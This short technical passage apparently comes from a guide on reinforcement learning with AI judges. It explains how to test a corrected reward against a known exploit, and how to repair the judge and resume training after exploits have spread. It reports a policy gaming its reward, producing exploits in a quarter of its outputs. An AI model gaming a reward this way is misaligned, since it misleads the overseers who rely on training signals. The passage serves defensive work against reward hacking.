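Before the training run, the developer should test the corrected reward by putting a known exploit into a group of ordinary outputs, repeating the random draw many thousands of times, and passing the rewards through the actual training code, including normalisation, clipping and the optimiser. If the exploit becomes more probable on average, the run should not start, however carefully the reward was corrected.

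After a pause, the developer searches the stored outputs for the same exploit, repairs the judge and scores those outputs again. Going back to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread is cautious but not always necessary. In the programming task, the fewest-accepted-first checks removed exploits from a policy that already produced them in a quarter of its outputs. Training can resume once the repaired judge no longer overrates the known exploit and 300 new checks on the policy to be trained further have come back clean.
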